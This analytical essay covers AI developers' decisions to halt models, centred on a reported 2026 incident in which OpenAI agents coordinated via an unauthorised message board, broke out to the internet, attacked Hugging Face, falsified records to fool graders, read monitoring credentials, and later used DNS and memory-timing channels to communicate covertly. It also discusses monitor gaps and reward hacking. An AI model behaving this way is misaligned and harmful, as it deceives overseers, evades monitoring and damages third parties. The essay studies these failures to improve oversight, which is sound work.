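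Bonta is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He says OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of those as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would still matter more than the fine.

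The lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and no court has ruled on it yet. Judges can issue temporary orders within days when a case is urgent, but not for a danger that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Powers on paper and in use

| Who | Advise | Block a release | Stop training or internal use | Replace the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | No | No |
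| OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate | — | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Yes | Through its committee | Unclear | Yes, it appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Anthropic's chief executive | — | In practice, but the last word is unclear | In practice | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Only through directors | Only through directors | Yes, four of seven directors |
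| Anthropic's co-founders, as shareholders | Yes | Only through directors | Only through directors | Three of seven directors |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, in the EU | No clear power | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Yes | No | No | No |
| California, at present | Yes | No | No | No |
| California, if the November proposals become law | Yes | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency | No |
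| A court, if somebody sues | — | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

A body that holds one of these powers may not be able to use it effectively. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. When the company restructured in 2025, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

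Kolter had to testify at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. He said that his committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This suggests that the power to block a release is real. It tells us less about what would happen in a harder case, because we don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or how much money was at stake. If the committee only asked for an extra week of testing, it may not know whether the company would accept a six-month halt.

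The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident is still unknown. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the test that was running, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Whatever the memorandum allows, the staff dealing with the alert were the ones who had a chance to stop the test that day. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone had told the committee about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its agents. It also found no evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff who could have looked for them.

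## Does evidence of misalignment reach the people who decide?

OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June that agents in a test were behaving strangely, but its Safety and Security Committee apparently didn't. A body that can halt a model can't use that power unless someone tells it there may be a reason to.

In a large company, the person who notices a problem is rarely the one who can order a halt. She tells her team leader, who tells a director, who may tell an executive, who decides whether to tell the board. At each step, someone decides whether the problem is worth the next person's time and how to describe it.

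### How a warning gets weaker

James March and Herbert Simon described one cause, which they called uncertainty absorption, in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence, then passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient is in a poor position to check it, so whoever wrote the summary has more or less settled the question.

Suppose five teams test different parts of a model, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that it has found a serious problem. Each team honestly reports that its part is probably fine, so the director tells the chief executive that the model is probably fine. If the five chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one team has found a serious problem, and the chief executive believes something that is probably false.

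Organisations need summaries because no chief executive could read every test result, but keeping the five 20% figures would hardly have lengthened the summary.

People can also stop recognising a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People notice that something isn't behaving as it should, look into it and decide that it's acceptable. They then judge the next problem against this lower standard. After the problem has recurred enough times without causing harm, nobody thinks it's worth reporting.

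Bad news is also unpleasant to deliver. In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had people pass on a message asking someone to phone home. Participants were more likely to mention that the news waiting was good than that it was bad. At work, the messenger also has a career to think about. Suppose a researcher expects to lose as much from a false alarm as she would gain from a correct one. She will speak up only if she thinks the problem is more likely than not to be real, while her company might want to hear about a 5% chance of losing control of a model.

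Secrecy reduces the number of people who could speak up. If ten people outside the chain of command know about a strange result, and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it to somebody senior, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If only two of them may know, it falls to about 10%. AI companies have good reasons for secrecy, since a stolen model could be dangerous, but it also means that fewer warnings reach senior staff.

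### Challenger

Vaughan developed her idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The morning was unusually cold, and rubber seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas leak through.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging the seals. The original design allowed for no damage. When some appeared in 1981, the engineers and NASA's managers analysed it and judged it acceptable, and they did the same when more appeared on later flights. In one case the gas had eaten a third of the way into a seal, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no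 safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the damaged seals had gone through one official review after another. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan's account suggests that a company may not be able to solve the problem by adding reviews.

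On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's booster managers objected. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk among themselves, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then rejoined the call and recommended launching.

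NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, with the contractors at the bottom. The engineers' warning reached the level above them but went no higher. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had at first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected.

The top officials never received a full account of the evidence, and they might have launched even if they had. The engineers' charts didn't make the link between cold and seal damage obvious, and a flight on a warm day had also come back with damaged seals.

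Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, and managers at around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose just one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, slightly worse than the engineers' estimate. Such a gap also affects how managers treat warnings, because a manager who thinks failure is almost impossible will assume that an engineer who warns of it has made a mistake.

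### The chance that a warning gets through

Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of a fairly healthy organisation, where the people at each level pass it on with a probability of 0.8. It reaches the top with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

If there were also a side channel, such as a safety researcher who can write directly to the board, and it delivered the warning with a probability of 0.3, the board would hear nothing only if both routes failed. The probability of that is 0.59 × 0.7, or about 41%, so the warning would arrive 59% of the time. Raising all four levels from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring the figure to 66%. The side channel therefore gives most of the benefit of halving the failures at every level, and is probably much easier to arrange.

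This holds only if the side channel is independent of the chain. Challenger's joint had two seals so that the second could hold if the first failed, but both were exposed to the same cold. Similarly, if the researcher who is allowed to write to the board fears the same executive as everyone in the chain, she is least likely to write when the board most needs to hear from her. If the side channel fails whenever the chain does, the figure stays at 41%.

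The calculation also ignores false alarms. If people pass on trivial warnings as readily as serious ones, the board will soon stop reading warnings. The levels in between are useful when they stop trivial warnings more often than serious ones, but someone who has never seen a particular kind of danger may not be able to tell which warnings are serious.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

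OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August 2026, includes a timeline that shows who noticed what. The trouble began in May, when agents in training ran into tasks they couldn't complete with the files they had. They started leaving notes for one another in a shared system, and the notes grew into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

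| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Agents in a hacking test using the board and moving through the network | Staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
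| 5–6 July | Incident responders, after the shared system crashed | Agents had taken control of that system | OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intruder had broken into its servers | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Responders, after another automatic alert | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

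Three groups at OpenAI had seen part of the problem before the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. By then the on-call staff had known about the board for eight days, and the internal team for nearly six weeks. The shared system was already offline, so the leaders could have left the hacking tests switched off without interrupting anything. Instead the tests resumed, and within two days agents had built a new message board.

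When OpenAI did recognise the danger, on 19 July, responders began shutting the test down less than six hours after the alert. That was too late to prevent a good deal of damage, but it suggests that OpenAI did not lack the authority or the will to stop in June. Responders in June had received similar alerts about the same kind of test but drew a different conclusion.

Staff could easily have taken the earlier signs for something familiar. The test measures how well a model can hack, so some alarming activity is to be expected. Cheating is also routine. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a long-standing problem in all the leading models. Developers often want a model to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to tell which ones count as cheating. OpenAI later found that cheating had been rising over the training runs behind the incident.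 This looks like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, although two months is short compared with NASA's five years, and nobody outside OpenAI has interviewed the staff about what they were thinking.

The delay also mattered because the agents that built the new board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unauthorised internet access were still available. If a warning had led to a halt in May, OpenAI might have trained a different model.

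Much of the evidence was also in plain English, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. OpenAI says they were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the people or programs grading them. The company already had an automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions in its products, but it wasn't switched on in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on a sample of the records, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

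OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test or approve restarting it.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents must see many oddities, most of which turn out to be harmless. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from a UN body of forty experts, also identifies a simpler problem, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. With better security, fewer people would have had to interpret ambiguous signs correctly.

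### How much outsiders could find out

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

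About 7% of the agents' records that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic marker would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They weren't trying to fool OpenAI's leaders, but the altered records could mislead anyone who read them, so investigators can't assume that agents' records are accurate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also read access credentials belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Reading credentials falls far short of disabling the tool, but it is a small step toward the takeover scenarios in which AI deceives the committee overseeing it.

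The investigation, the most independent account of the incident, barely addresses why the early warnings led to no action. OpenAI set its scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the May incidents and OpenAI's own response. The account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, except a general description of the terms. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it, and OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that while drafting they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some judgment calls, but they stand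 by their conclusions. Employees feel the same pressure when they soften bad news for their bosses.

On LessWrong, where the report was copied as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter called the terms extremely restrictive and blamed OpenAI for them. He wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for something similar. It wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. METR has counted 44 cases in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment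 or faked results.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* relies on METR's investigation and the two companies' disclosures, so it adds little evidence about the incident itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising it, say engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after a July audit. On this reading, the warning failed mainly because people didn't recognise it, and only partly because they didn't pass it on.

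The panel also says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Anthropic's experience supports this. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Finding this evidence required no leak or confession, because it was already in the company's files, but nobody looked for it until OpenAI's disclosure.

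### Three dismissals and a resignation

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council to give their side.

Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says the company was still developing its policies as the investigation went on, and that he followed the policies in place at the time. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable by people. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment. She says she had asked the IT department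 to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking to the press. They also mention rumours about a shared memo to the board, and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised that allegation with them.

OpenAI gives a different account. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the allegation that the three shared information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express prints in full, the company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They also mentioned a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter, which they did not describe because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They said, "We have not and do not terminate any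 of our employees for raising concerns."

Outsiders can't settle this. Korbak had publicly said that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and glad to be allowed to say so, which is some evidence that the company tolerated criticism. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. An undisclosed breach could be serious or trivial, and a company would have reasons to keep quiet whether its case was good or bad.

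The flow of information depends most on what the remaining staff believe. Wang told them that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If they half believe her, each level in the chain might pass on a warning 70% of the time instead of 80%, and the side channel might work 10% of the time instead of 30%. The chance that a warning reaches the top would then fall from 59% to 32%. These figures are invented, but they show how the effect adds up when people at every level become slightly less willing to pass on warnings. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three.

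The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and would help whichever account is true. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

In the same week, David Robinson explained in the Atlantic why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says he wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, so he knew better than most how test results become a public summary. He thinks AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch with too little room for care. He blames the culture and doesn't think new rules or laws would be enough. He wants AI companies to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, which have back-up systems to catch human errors.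 OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson's proposed back-up system is a side channel, so it is consistent with the arithmetic. But his diagnosis makes the remedy harder to apply, because if the problem is a company's culture, it will probably affect any new channel the company sets up for itself.

### Whistleblowers and evaluators inside the company

Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to report bad news. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects employees who assess serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, the federal government or someone at the company with the authority to investigate. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and must share the reports with their directors at least quarterly.

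This would help a researcher who knows that something is badly wrong and fears for her job. It wouldn't have helped much in May, when a team saw some agents behaving oddly but didn't recognise the danger and had no reason to think that anyone was covering up a catastrophe. Six weeks passed between the team's discovery and the day OpenAI restarted its tests, so a quarterly report had slightly less than an even chance of reaching the directors in that time. The list of people to whom an employee may safely report also doesn't include outside research groups such as METR.

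Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let them in, and on 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising the contracts. The evaluators' main advantage is that they can look for problems without waiting for someone to report them. An evaluator reading agents' reasoning in May might have been surprised by the message board because she wouldn't have spent months getting used to the models' habits. Evaluators also don't rely on the people whose projects they criticise for promotion.

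Her usefulness depends on whom she can tell. If she can report straight to the board, her warning bypasses the four levels that everyone else's must pass through, but it doesn't if she must hand her findings to the team she is checking. Even with direct access to the board, she can only warn, because the authority to stop a run stays with whoever already held it.

She also needs help from the staff, because no outsider could read everything that tens of thousands of agents write. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long records and handed much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. An employee who points out which record to read can save an evaluator weeks. Mowshowitz quotes a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, who says that embedded evaluators work only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with them and with executives. The dismissals may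 therefore have weakened the new channel before it opened.

Aviation has had warnings that stayed inside one company. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived nearly the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. The United States then set up a confidential reporting scheme, run by NASA, which gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own unintentional errors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists aviation among the fields whose methods governments might borrow. A similar scheme for AI would be harder to run because people may not recognize a near miss, as the United crew did.

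These schemes all make it easier to speak up, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would also make warnings harder to ignore. They want companies to record each important decision before acting on it, including any objections and whether the person in charge accepted them. If that person overrides a warning, his name goes on the public summary, while the objector's name goes only to an outside supervisor. The protection for objectors is borrowed from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. At OpenAI, such a record would have put a name and a written reason next to the advice of 27 June, if the staff on call had considered it an important decision.

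## How strong must the evidence be before a developer halts?

On 27 June the on-call staff at OpenAI had evidence that agents were misbehaving, but judged it too weak to justify stopping the test. A warning can fail even when it reaches someone who could act on it, because she may think it is probably nothing. How sure she needs to be before stopping depends on how bad a needless stop would be compared with wrongly carrying on.

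### Two ways to be wrong

Signal detection theory grew out of radar work in the 1940s and 1950s, when operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. Psychologists later applied it to other judgments made from imperfect evidence. A head teacher who reads a forecast of heavy snow faces this kind of judgment. Closing the school is a hit if it snows and a false alarm if it doesn't, in which case the parents of four hundred children have arranged childcare unnecessarily. Opening it is a miss if it snows. For an AI developer, a false alarm means halting a safe system, and a miss means continuing with a dangerous one.

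The head teacher could make fewer mistakes with a forecast that separates snowy days from dry ones more reliably. Changing how much snow the forecast must show before she closes the school would only replace some unnecessary closures with snowy days when the school stays open, or the reverse.

Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous, and a test gives each model a suspicion score. Dangerous models tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a developer using the same test could get any of these results, depending on the threshold it chooses.

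| Bar | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66% | 10% | 42% |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Low | 90% | 34% | 23% |

A better test might flag 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, which this test can't do at any threshold. But better tests cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its statement about the August pause, estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

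People who disagree about a halt may disagree about what the evidence shows or about how strong it must be. In AI 2027, the sceptics on the committee argue that the alarms may be false and that America can't risk losing its lead. More tests of Agent-4 could settle only the first argument. The slowdown ending works because the researchers improve the evidence until even the company's leaders agree to shut Agent-4 down.

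### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the probability of danger above which the decider halts. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_false the loss from halting a safe model, and C_miss the loss from continuing with a dangerous one. Each loss is relative to the right decision.

Halting is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Continuing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Halting is therefore better when

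p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is 50% if the two are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

In the middle row of the table, if 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test goes off for 80 of them and for 180 of the 900 safe ones. That makes 260 alarms, 80 of them real, so the probability that a model is dangerous after one alarm is 31%. Many people would guess close to 80%, because they forget how many safe models can set off the test by accident.

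If the developer runs a second, independent test on those 260 models, it flags 64 of the 80 dangerous ones and 36 of the 180 safe ones. A model that both tests flag therefore has a 64% chance of being dangerous.

A decider who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 10%, so she halts at the first alarm. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 50% and waits for the second. Both have read the evidence correctly. The first decider was undecided before the test, because one model in ten is dangerous. She continues only if the test raises no alarm, which lowers the probability of danger below 3%.

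In this example, anyone who thinks a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm should halt at the first alarm. Most people who worry about AI takeover would put the ratio much higher, yet developers often wait for more evidence. Some may wait because they start from a lower estimate of the danger. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, the probability that this one is dangerous is 4% after one alarm and 14% after two. A manager who started from the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers gave for losing a shuttle would put the probability at about 1 in 6,000 after both alarms, and would probably not halt.

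### When two alarms are really one

Multiplying the evidence like this is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that a safe model that sets off one by accident is no more likely than other safe models to set off the second. Tests of the same model are seldom independent. For example, if both tests examine the model's written reasoning, a safe model with a harmless habit of speculating about being switched off will probably set off both.

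Suppose a safe model that has set off the first test has a 60% chance of setting off the second, instead of 20%, and a dangerous one has a 90% chance. Two alarms then raise the probability of danger to only 40%. A decider who halts at 50% should continue, but she would have halted if she had wrongly treated the tests as independent.

Tests that find nothing can also mislead her. If two independent tests found nothing, the probability would fall to 0.7%. But a model that knows when it is being tested can behave well both times. If the second test only repeats the first, the probability stays at about 3%, about four times as high.

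*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong page, includes an imagined crisis at the company. After finding signs of misalignment, the company retrains part of its model with three experimental sets of alignment data, each of which reduces the model's abilities by 1%. The results are inconclusive, because the model can tell it is being tested and might be hiding subtler goals. After three weeks, 40% of the staff are working on the problem, the company's lead is down to a month, and everyone is eager to release one of the inconclusive versions. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, but a test with different weaknesses might, such as one that examines the model's internal activity instead of its behaviour.

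### Who pays for each mistake

A developer that halts over a false alarm bears most of the loss, in revenue and perhaps in its lead over competitors. Anthropic warned investors about both risks in October, in the filing for its share sale, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Failing to halt when the danger is real could harm everyone, but the company can't lose more than it is worth.

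Suppose a halt costs a company $10 billion, and a disaster would destroy the whole company, worth $990 billion. Halting is in the company's interest if the probability of disaster is above 1%. If the disaster would also cost the rest of the world a hundred times as much, halting is in the world's interest above about 0.01%. A chief executive who cares only about her shareholders would therefore accept a risk up to a hundred times too high for the world, even if she makes no errors.

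A developer may also doubt that halting would prevent a takeover. Suppose a takeover would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary halt, so that the threshold for halting is about 1%. If a rival would build much the same system anyway, halting might have only a one in twenty chance of preventing a takeover. Its expected benefit would then be a twentieth as large, and the threshold would rise to about 17%. So OpenBrain's leaders could be as frightened of Agent-4 as the safety team is and still demand much more evidence before halting, because DeepCent is two months behind.

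An agreement between rivals would lower the threshold for a halt in two ways. The company that stopped would lose less, because nobody would overtake it, and the halt would be more likely to work. This is a better argument for common rules than the usual one about fairness. Business Standard reports that OpenAI wants industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety aren't at a disadvantage. Those standards should also make OpenAI's own staff more willing to halt.

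A smaller halt also disrupts less work, so it should need less evidence. OpenAI's August statement describes a new rule for its most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If "conclusively" means 95% sure, they would pause at anything above a 5% chance that the alert is real. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas under the old practice in June they needed a reason to stop it.

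OpenAI has also made it easier to stop one task without stopping everything. The Russian-language outlet The Insider describes a system called Control Room, in which every research task needs permission before the model can produce any output. A task stops within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to stop it. If Control Room fails, no model gets permission until it recovers. The system limits the disruption from a false alarm about a single task, but it's little help when the doubt concerns the model itself, because the company would then have to stop every task that uses it.

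OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, extends the same idea to whole training runs. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the nuclear industry, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. If the evidence were ambiguous, like that about Agent-4, a company that had to prove safety would stop, even though it would have carried on if it had needed proof of danger before halting.

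### Crying wolf

A low threshold produces many false alarms even when it's the right one. In the example, the decider who halts at the first alarm is wrong 69% of the time. Her staff and investors see repeated halts that seem to have been unnecessary, and they may stop listening to her.

The evidence for this cry-wolf effect is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false. A typical difference in that share between areas was associated with roughly 12–29% more deaths. But for *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in one summer and found that an earlier false alarm had made little difference to who evacuated when the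 next hurricane approached.

These studies cover warnings that differ in how easily people can check them. A tornado warning gives people a few minutes and seldom any way to verify it. People on the coast can watch a hurricane approach for days and, if the forecast was wrong, see why. An AI company's warnings are more like tornado warnings, because outsiders can't examine the model. This is a reason for a developer that halts to publish what it found as well as the fact that it stopped.

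Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied surprise attacks, described the same effect in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Leaders have usually had some warning before an attack, but it was ambiguous and they had reasons to discount it. Betts warned that making the warning system more sensitive produces more false alarms, and that leaders then respond less to each one, which cancels part of the benefit.

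In the spring of 1973, Israel's army chief feared an imminent Egyptian attack and put the army on an expensive alert, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came. In October signs of an attack appeared again, intelligence again thought war unlikely, and Israel ordered a full mobilisation only on the morning that Egypt and Syria attacked. The spring alert may not have been a false alarm, since some accounts say that Egypt had meant to attack then and postponed it.

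The threshold still matters despite Betts's argument. In the table, lowering the bar from high to low raises the share of dangerous models that the test flags from 66% to 90%, and leaders would have to ignore many alarms to cancel that out. His point does apply to the 10% that the test misses even at the low bar, because a company that halts at every alarm will still continue with those.

His conclusion is harder to apply to AI takeover. He thought countries should accept that surprises will happen and prepare to survive them, as Israel survived in 1973. Nobody can prepare to recover from a disaster whose defining feature is that people don't regain control. That is a reason to set a much lower threshold than generals use, even if that means more false alarms.

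AI companies already have a credibility problem. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic's delay, complains of hearing the same warnings since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model because it might be dangerous. It also notes that this year's warnings have tended to come close to a product launch or a financing. After seven years of such warnings, a sceptic might well ignore a real one.

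### OpenAI's two pauses

If the cry-wolf effect depends on false alarms, people must be able to recognise them. They can tell within a day whether a snow forecast was wrong. But if a developer halts a model and no harm follows, it may be hard to tell whether the halt prevented the harm or the danger never existed.

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It later announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It said its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave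 no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

The alarm was correct about what the agents had already done. It is less clear whether the paused runs would have gone wrong, but an incident a month later suggests that the worry was justified. On 20 September OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Insider reports that a monitoring model detected it sending messages to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up web addresses. The company may have resumed before anyone had found the earlier fault, although the September fault could have been unrelated.

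The second pause covered more and lasted 11 days, until 1 October. Business Standard reports that OpenAI believes the pause hurt it competitively. This time the company used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used software flaws and misconfigured services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes how supposedly isolated agents exchanged information without a network connection, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

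So the September alarm was real, at least as a sign that OpenAI's defences were weak. We know this only because the company investigated. If it had waited 11 days, corrected the one configuration error and resumed, the pause would have looked like an overreaction. A halt can therefore produce the evidence that justifies it, so a developer should probably decide before halting what it will test.

The pause didn't settle whether the model was dangerous. A model that reaches a chatbot may be trying to finish its task by any available means, which is worrying but far from planning a takeover. OpenAI left the question of danger open and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

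The decision to resume rested partly on OpenAI's own assessment, which said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of an earlier review, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. When a monitor has a gap like that, a lack of alerts is weak evidence of safety, and every test that relies on the monitor has the same flaw.

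### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The warning came from its own tests and researchers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The halt cost OpenAI sales of a model it had been about to launch, but the company doesn't seem to have given a figure.

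In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision. He compared it to asking whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But a carmaker can measure how often its brakes fail, and Baronchelli himself says that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

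Fazl Barez of Oxford University points out that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. A later, improved version might pass because OpenAI has fixed the problem, or because the model has learned those tests. In the second case, the developer has weakened its evidence about the model, even though the model appears to have improved.

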